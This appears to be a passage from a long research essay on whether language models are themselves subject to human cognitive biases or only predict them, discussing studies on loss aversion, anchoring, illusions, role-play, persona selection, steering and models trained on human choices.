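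Newer networks also show illusion-like effects. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which image generators showed humanlike shifts in brightness. It also cites a 2026 study in which networks trained to rebuild pictures from their edges filled in surfaces as people do.

A vision-language model might give the human answer to the Müller-Lyer figure because the part that processes images distorts the lengths, because the part that processes language recalls the caption, or both. To test these explanations, researchers could train two models identically, except that one receives no illusion pictures and no text about illusions. If the fins shifted both models' length estimates by the same amount, a model would not need to have seen or read about illusions to show the effect.

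### Telling a model what people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih instead added reports of human behavior to the prompt. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B in four studies, with 100 separate conversations for each model in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one to one. The models read in the prompt that people nonetheless treat the two differently and, for instance, prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then gave their own preferences between a sure amount and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. In half of the conversations, the currencies swapped roles.

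When the sure amount was also 10, choosing it gave up no expected value, and 37.5 percent of the simulated participants took it in the currency people liked but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5, choosing it gave up half the expected value, and 17 percent did so. The paper gives the overall effect of people's preference as d = 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, both fairly large (d is the difference between conditions in standard deviations).

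This needn't be irrational, because a currency that other people like could be more useful to hold, whatever the official exchange rate. In the second study, the models therefore read about choices that reveal no preference between the currencies, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, since anyone who thinks the two are equal would choose the larger amount. The models still favored the currency people had chosen (d = 0.72), and GPT-4o inferred in every conversation that people preferred it.

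Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical, but the prompt encouraged it. The prompt still began with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", then presented the choices as the details of that difference. Human readers might also conclude that people like Tenits better, but the researchers didn't test any. The lottery description always named the favored currency first, so a tendency to prefer the first option could have added to the effect.

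### Loss aversion on request

The third and fourth studies were about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Each model decided whether to accept a series of coin tosses that would win $6 or lose some other amount. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated loss aversion from the point at which the model began to refuse:

loss aversion = average of (6 ÷ largest loss accepted) and (6 ÷ smallest loss refused)

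When the possible win is $6, a model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 scores (1.5 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 1.35. The scale is coarse near 1, so a model that maximizes expected value scores 1.10 if it refuses the even bet, to win or lose $6, and 0.93 if it accepts. Scores from 0.93 to 1.10 are therefore not evidence of bias in either direction.

In the third study, the models first read about an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite, gain seeking. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. In the fourth, they read the abstract of a real meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. One put people's loss aversion at 1.96, another at 1.31 and a third, which Yechiam co-wrote, at 1.07. GPT-4o also read the full papers in a separate test. These are the models' average scores, without the middle paper:

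| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse people, sample of 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse people, sample of 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking people, sample of 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking people, sample of 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper reporting 1.96 | 1.52 | not tested |
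| Full paper reporting 1.07 | 1.08 | not tested |

In the third study, Qwen scored almost exactly what it would have by copying the majority on every bet (1.75 for the loss-averse report and 0.93 for the gain-seeking one). Copying the loss-averse majority meant refusing bets with a positive expected value, such as a coin toss to win $6 or lose $4. Copying the gain-seeking majority didn't lower the expected winnings, because it only meant accepting the even bet. GPT-4o moved in the same directions but copied the majority less closely.

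The size of the sample made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, since a small sample may not represent people in general. But about 40 percent of the loss-averse group accepted the bet to win $6 or lose $5, compared with about 80 percent of the gain-seeking group. Even with 43 people, the margin of error is only about 15 points, so the small sample was informative about people. The more serious problem is that neither sample gave the models any reason to value their own losses differently.

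In the fourth study, GPT-4o accepted 105 percent more bets after reading the abstract that reported almost no loss aversion than after reading the one that reported the most. For Qwen, the difference was 9 percent. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, the difference was 51 percent. The meta-analysis that reported a loss aversion of 1.31 led to results in between.

Before each abstract or paper, however, the prompt told the model to answer "using \*only\* the information provided below". The only information a paper on loss aversion gives about whether to accept a bet is how other people decide. A cooperative person given the same instruction might well answer as the people in the paper would, and then accept quite different bets with their own money. The instruction is a strong demand characteristic, in Orne's sense, and it may have turned a question about the model's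 own judgment into one about how people would judge. The control condition had neither a paper nor this instruction, so comparing it with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the paper.

The instruction can't explain all the effects, because the first three studies reported effects without it. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two most different reports was about 0.74 with the instruction, in the fourth study, and less than 0.2 without it, in the third. For Qwen, the gap was about 0.12 with the instruction and 0.8 without it. Measuring the instruction's effect would require presenting the same paper with and without it. The phrase "your own preferences" is also ambiguous in the same way as "you" in the gambling experiment by Liu and colleagues.

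Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Their control condition gives reason to doubt that training alone has this effect. GPT-4o had almost certainly been trained on many descriptions of loss aversion, one of the most famous findings in behavioral economics. Yet without a paper in the prompt, it scored 1.09, about what a model that maximizes expected value and refuses the even bet would score. Qwen's control answers leaned toward gain seeking. The reports seem to have affected answers when they were in the prompt.

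The reports' influence also depended on whether the model gave its decisions one at a time or all together. In a further test, GPT-4o gave its decisions on all the bets together, and the reports made a difference only on the even bet, where following people cost nothing.

### When imitated reactions become a model's own answers

Training can have more lasting effects than a prompt. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of about 343 reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but almost never named that belief.

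The researchers then gave the models 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, and recorded which reply each model assigned the highest probability. They focused on questions unlike those in training, such as why something happened or what the person would do next. Before training, the models chose the reply matching any given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average. Training on a belief increased how often they chose the matching reply by 14 to 24 percentage points.

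Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways to find out when imitation affects a model's own answers. The figures are the percentage-point increases for the three models they tested this way.

| The sentences appeared as | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
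| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

A model's answers changed the most when it learned to produce the sentences as its own replies. But learning what Sam thought had at least three-quarters of that effect, even though those sentences gave the model no information about itself. The entries in the first-person thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the use of "I" isn't the main factor.

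The models kept some distinction between themselves and Sam. Those trained on Sam's thoughts changed their answers about Sam somewhat more, and those trained on their own replies changed their answers about themselves more. But the difference was only 2 to 4 points, and answers about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by similar amounts. Training a model on Sam's thoughts therefore also changed its answers about Jordan and about itself.

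Some of the effects reached unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to factual questions and compared models trained on the belief of being incapable with those trained on the belief of being capable. On questions both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. The phrase appeared in only 4 of their 343 training reactions, so the models weren't simply repeating it.

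It is less clear that the models acquired a belief. When the researchers corrected for how probable each reply was after a neutral prompt, Llama's 22-point increase fell to about 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the increase seems to have come from training that made certain kinds of reply more likely in any situation. The effect was also weaker, though still present, when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of an ordinary person talking to a counselor. The model may have learned to play a character by default. Describing the belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced most of the effects on other tasks.

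Wu and colleagues studied attitudes toward oneself, but their method would also work well for studying biases. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on estimates anchored to irrelevant numbers, presented as its own answers, and another copy on the same estimates, presented as those of a person named Sam. If the second copy's own estimates also moved toward irrelevant numbers, learning about a human bias would have made the model subject to it, or at least made it answer as if it were.

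### Removing one and keeping the other

A more demanding test would change own judgment and predicted human judgment separately in one model. Model B, in the example of the jar of beans, showed nearly the same shift in both. Suppose that an experimenter finds two edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model, with these invented results:

| | B_own | B_pred |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 36 | 38 |
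| First edit | 3 | 37 |
| Second edit | 35 | 4 |

The first edit removes the model's own bias but leaves its prediction of people intact, and the second does the reverse. Together they would show that neither answer depends on the other, which comparing the unedited answers could not show. If the second edit instead reduced both numbers to about 4, that would suggest the model's own estimate had depended on its information about people. If every edit that removed the model's own bias also removed the prediction, the model might be predicting people by simulation, or both answers might come from one source.

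Either result alone would be less convincing. The first edit might leave the prediction intact only because even a damaged model can easily recall a well-known human bias.

An edit can be further training or a direct change to internal activity. Mao and colleagues came close to the first kind by training a model on color illusions, but this may only have taught the model which answer goes with which question. After such training, the experimenter should check tasks that depend on the estimate without asking for it, such as choosing a container for the beans.

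Researchers often use steering to change a model's internal activity directly. They find a direction in the activity that distinguishes biased from unbiased answers, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Wu and colleagues used a similar method for the beliefs they studied, and found that adding a single direction to an untrained model reproduced 30 to 60 percent of the effect of training.

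Huang and colleagues used steering against cognitive biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Before steering, the models' bias scores in four families of bias ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. At the best setting for each model and family, every score fell to exactly 0. However, a search over many settings can find some that stop a model from responding to the question at all, which would also give a score of 0. To show convincingly that steering removed a bias, a study needs evidence that the steered model can still do the task. To separate being subject to the bias from modeling it, the study also needs the steered model's predictions about people.

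Finding a bias inside a model also doesn't show whether the model is subject to the bias or modeling it. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, examined six image generators, which learn to recover pictures from noise. They used 35 color illusions, each containing two physically identical regions that look different to people. Every generator had layers whose activity differed between the two regions. The differences were weaker in the three image classifiers they tested.

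Ranka and Chopra switched off 140 illusion-sensitive channels in one layer of a generator trained on pictures of churches. This reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for randomly chosen channels. When they chose the channels without using the image they were testing, the typical reduction was about half as large. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 35 images. They then copied the illusion-related activity into the processing of ordinary pictures in four of the generators and found no measurable change in the finished images.

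A language model might similarly represent how an anchor affects people without using that information in its own estimate. Finding such a representation would be evidence that it can model the bias. To show that it is subject to the bias, an experimenter would have to change the representation and see the model's own estimate change. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yechiam and Tarabeih tried to remove a model's own bias while preserving its predictions about people, or to remove those predictions while preserving the bias.

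## Whether a system trained to predict people has judgments of its own

Every design so far assumes that a model has judgments of its own to compare with its predictions. Some philosophers and AI researchers would reject that assumption, for reasons like these:

1. Developers train a language model to predict how human text continues.
2. So each of its answers is a prediction of what someone would write next.
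3. Asking for the model's "own" estimate only changes who that someone is.
4. So "own judgment" is the judgment of one more character.

If this is right, the experimenter with the jar of beans compared two predictions, one about an accurate assistant and one about people in a study, rather than an estimate and a prediction.

### Role play all the way down

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a language model only predicts how a fragment of text might continue, even after further training on human feedback. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) extend this argument to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a character, usually a helpful one, and the model continues the text as that character would. They argue that "it is role-play all the way down," with no true voice underneath, so users who coax a chatbot into making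 threats are mistaken if they think they have exposed its real nature.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes or no to each question, and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Likewise, it may have no settled estimate of the number of beans until someone asks for one.

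However, the role-play view distinguishes between kinds of false answers. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions, Shanahan and colleagues describe it as playing a truthful character with out-of-date information. It should give much the same answer every time, whereas a model that is making things up will vary its answers, and one playing a deceiver will change them to suit the listener. An anchored estimate that appears whatever character the model plays would resemble the mistake about France. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument to models that haven't had further training, and say it is unclear how such training affects their view.

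In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior this explains, but they think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel.

They also describe a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may have been mistaken too. The same distinction applies to bias. If a model is playing an anchored participant and guesses 140 beans, the mistake belongs to the character. If it guesses 136 when the prompt asks for the most accurate count possible, the mistake is more likely to be the model's own.

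One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's traits can influence text outside its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to request a probability calculation or a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message with the result of the flip. It wrote "heads", the harmless outcome, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before its further training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. This is evidence about preferences, but a similar test could use the beans. The model would continue a story in which someone tips out the jar and counts them, and the experimenter would check whether the number on the label shifted the count.

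In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether models really believe anything by calling them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers stipulates the term "quasi-belief", borrowing one theory's definition of belief without claiming that the theory is correct. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that the characters themselves count as having minds. The experiments need only something like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs.

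### What training does and doesn't show

The objection is weakest where it infers what a system computes from how it was trained. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that predicting the next word covers many tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is an arithmetic problem, so a model can predict text and do arithmetic at the same time.

They also object that the next-word explanation is uninformative because it fits whatever a model does. A model is predicting the next word both when it recognizes that an altered illusion contains no illusion and when it recites the textbook answer. The explanation therefore can't distinguish being subject to a bias from modeling it or recalling a known case.

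The network that reproduced the rotating snakes illusion was also trained only to predict, though it predicted video frames. Training a system to predict therefore doesn't prevent it from being subject to an illusion.

A language model differs because the text it predicts comes from people, but predicting an accurate person requires information about the world. To predict what a careful counter would write about the jar, a model needs an estimate of the beans. In a simple case,

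answer = estimate of the beans + correction for the person described

A model could predict each character's answer by starting from a shared estimate and adding a correction for that character. The correction is zero for someone who counts carefully and might be 40 for someone misled by the label. If the label shifts the shared estimate, it shifts the answer for every character, including the accurate ones. So even if every answer is a prediction about some character, the model can still have a shared estimate that is biased or unbiased.

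A model might instead have learned a separate answer for each character. An experimenter could test this by asking the model what a careful counter, a counting machine and a shopkeeper taking inventory would each report. If all three answers shifted similarly, that would suggest a shared estimate, though a shared tendency to repeat the label could also produce the shifts.

The objection is stronger for questions about experience. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on people's descriptions of their experiences may fully explain a model's descriptions of its own. "Which line looks longer?" can be a request for such a description, whereas anyone with a ruler can check the answer to "Which line is longer?"

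### Defining own judgment by what it does

A system's own judgment can also be defined by its function, as the estimate that guides its answers and actions when success depends on being right about the target property. This definition doesn't involve consciousness, sincerity or training, but it needs additions to handle a few awkward cases.

A psychologist may know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal but still see one as longer. If she cuts two strips of wood to match them, she will trust her ruler and cut equal strips, so by the functional definition she judges the lines equal. But if she has to cut the strips by eye from an unfamiliar drawing, the fins will probably mislead her. Her judgment depends on the tools and time available, so an experimenter has to state those conditions. Likewise, a model that is wrong when it answers immediately and right after reasoning has given its own judgment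 both times, under different conditions.

An expert who sees no color at all but has studied color illusions could predict which of two identical patches will look redder to other people. When matching paint, she would read a color meter, and the surrounding colors would not affect her match. She would model the illusion without being subject to it. If a shop paid her to predict customers' complaints, she would use her knowledge of the illusion, and her success would depend on being right about the customers, so the definition has to specify the target property.

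An actor playing a man who is afraid of a bridge will refuse to step on it during the play, then walk across it afterward to fetch his coat. His refusal isn't evidence of what he thinks about the bridge, because success on stage means being convincing. If he still avoided the bridge when the theater was empty and he wanted his coat, the fear would be his own.

Shanahan and colleagues, who hold the role-play view, remark that once a chatbot can affect the world, for instance by sending email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot." If a model with access to a bank account overpays because of an irrelevant number, the money is lost even if the model is only ever playing a character.

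The remaining case is a model that errs only when it plays a person. When gpt-oss-120B had no assigned character in Bose's conformity test, it followed the group only if the prompt named the experiment. The functional definition doesn't count this as the model's own judgment, because succeeding at that prompt plausibly meant behaving like a participant. But if a company builds the same role into a product that people use for advice, users who need the truth get the group's answer, so the judgment of the product (the model together with its standing instructions) is biased.

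The definition is hard to apply in practice because an experimenter can't be certain what a model treats as success, as with GPT-4o and the promised cash bonus. It helps to check whether the same shift appears in direct answers, practical choices and later reasoning.

### Testing whether a role changes what a model relies on

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran a check of this kind on false beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and collected false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that a substance called the ether carries light. In one test, they started a conversation in which the model had already made the claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

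After light training on 300 answers in character, Llama passed convincingly as the character, but it defended the false claims only 14.2 percent of the time and reasoned from them 34.5 percent of the time. It often took back the claim while still speaking as the character. More intensive training, which included self-descriptions written in character, raised these rates to 62.3 and 70.1 percent. With this training, the model behaved less like the actor who crosses the bridge after the play and more like the one who keeps avoiding it.

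Models can also back down out of politeness. The lightly trained models defended true claims from the character's era only 64.9 percent of the time. But they gave up false claims much more often than true ones, which politeness alone doesn't explain.

Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to measure how strongly the model represented each claim as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, light training raised the score of the characters' false beliefs only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.43. These beliefs scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before that training, which fits the researchers' concern that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

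The same challenge would be useful in tests of bias. After a model gives an anchored estimate, the experimenter could challenge the estimate, then ask the model to choose a container for the beans. If the model immediately abandons the estimate, the estimate was probably a guess or part of a role.

### Models trained on human choices

The objection is most convincing for a model built to imitate participants. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including every choice a participant made, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the text.

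Centaur keeps Llama's original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. During training, it was scored only on the words that recorded human choices, so it learned to predict what participants did and wasn't rewarded for reproducing the instructions. It predicted the choices of new participants better than Llama did, with an average score of 0.44 against 0.58 (lower is better). Minitaur, which Hou tested, is a smaller model of the same kind.

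For each choice, Centaur produces a set of probabilities:

P(next choice | description of the experiment and everything that has happened so far)

A researcher can read these probabilities as a prediction of a participant's choice, or have Centaur take part itself by drawing a choice at random from them. Suppose Centaur gives the sure option a probability of 0.7 when the wording is about gains and 0.4 when it is about losses. Its predicted framing effect is 30 percentage points. If it makes the choice a thousand times with each wording, its own framing effect will also be about 30 points. B_own and B_pred match by construction, so their agreement is not evidence of a shared psychological process. They can differ only if the researcher turns the probabilities into choices by another rule, as happened with Minitaur, or if the model's earlier choices lead it into different situations from the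 person's.

By the functional definition, these choices aren't Centaur's own judgments about the options, because it was trained to match people's choices whether or not they were right. But Centaur may be able to judge which gamble pays more on average. Binz and colleagues report that it did no worse than Llama on standard tests of ability. A researcher could ask Centaur this factual question in ordinary words, then switch off the added parameters and ask again.

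Asking Centaur what other people would do is further complicated because a perfect imitation of a participant would include the participant's mistakes about others. In the mug experiment, for instance, a perfect imitation of an owner would overestimate what buyers would pay. In another experiment, participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur, put in the participants' place, was right 64 percent of the time about people and 35 percent about the agent, which mirrored the human results.

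A newer model shows even more clearly that no single answer is privileged. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) followed 591 people through several tasks each and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. The model should predict cautious choices from a cautious person's record and bold choices from a bold person's. Since none of these records is the model's own, the objection that it has no judgments of its own seems right for choices produced this way.

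### Small changes of wording

A model trained to imitate people may not respond to a new situation as they do. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 descriptions of moral or immoral behavior and changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

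People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini also still condemned someone for closing an elevator door when the "elderly neighbor" outside was replaced with an "elderly mosquito". The table gives the results for all 30 items.

| | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating | Correlation with people on reworded items |
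|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.61 |

Every model's ratings of the original items correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 or higher. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar words more than to similar meanings and don't simulate human psychology.

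The evidence is strongest against the two GPT models. Centaur's correlation of 0.83 did not differ significantly from people's 0.54 after correction for multiple comparisons, but a separate test found that the rewording affected Centaur's ratings differently from people's (p = 0.003). Some of the human averages may also reflect disagreement or puzzlement. In the scenario where a man blocks his wife "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens", the average rating is close to zero, but individual ratings vary widely.

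Centaur did almost exactly as well as Llama, so training on human choices seems to have made little difference here. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur generalized better than Llama when a familiar decision task used magic carpets in place of spaceships, scoring 0.51 to Llama's 0.63 (lower is better). The two findings are compatible because Binz and colleagues reworded the problem without changing its structure, whereas Schröder and colleagues altered the meaning while keeping most of the words.

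The rewording test resembles Ullman's altered images, since a model can fail it by responding to the familiar version. The test doesn't distinguish a model's own judgment from its prediction of human judgment, because the models received the same instructions as the participants. A model that overlooks the mosquito will go wrong whether it is judging the action or predicting how people would judge it.

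### If no answer is the model's own

If the objection is right about all language models, B_own measures the shift in the answers of a character whose task is to be accurate. A doctor still consults that character, so the shift matters as much as before. Model A's two answers still show that it has information about people's mistake and keeps the mistake out of its estimate. Experiments that hide or reveal a test's name still measure how the name changes behavior, just as Orne could compare simulators with hypnotized students before anyone had settled what hypnosis is.

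The objection only slightly weakens tests with a checkable answer. When GPT-5 called visibly unequal circles equal, it was wrong about the picture whichever character was speaking. Researchers could still vary the true lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines to test whether the fins shift the point at which a model's answer changes. The objection doesn't apply to the image networks, because nobody trained them to predict what people write.

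If a model only ever speaks for characters, questions about appearance lose the most value as tests. "Which line looks longer?" requires a viewer, and the obvious viewer would be a human. The model's answer would then be another measure of B_pred, and comparing it with the answer to "Which line do most people say looks longer?" would test only whether the two wordings produce the same prediction.
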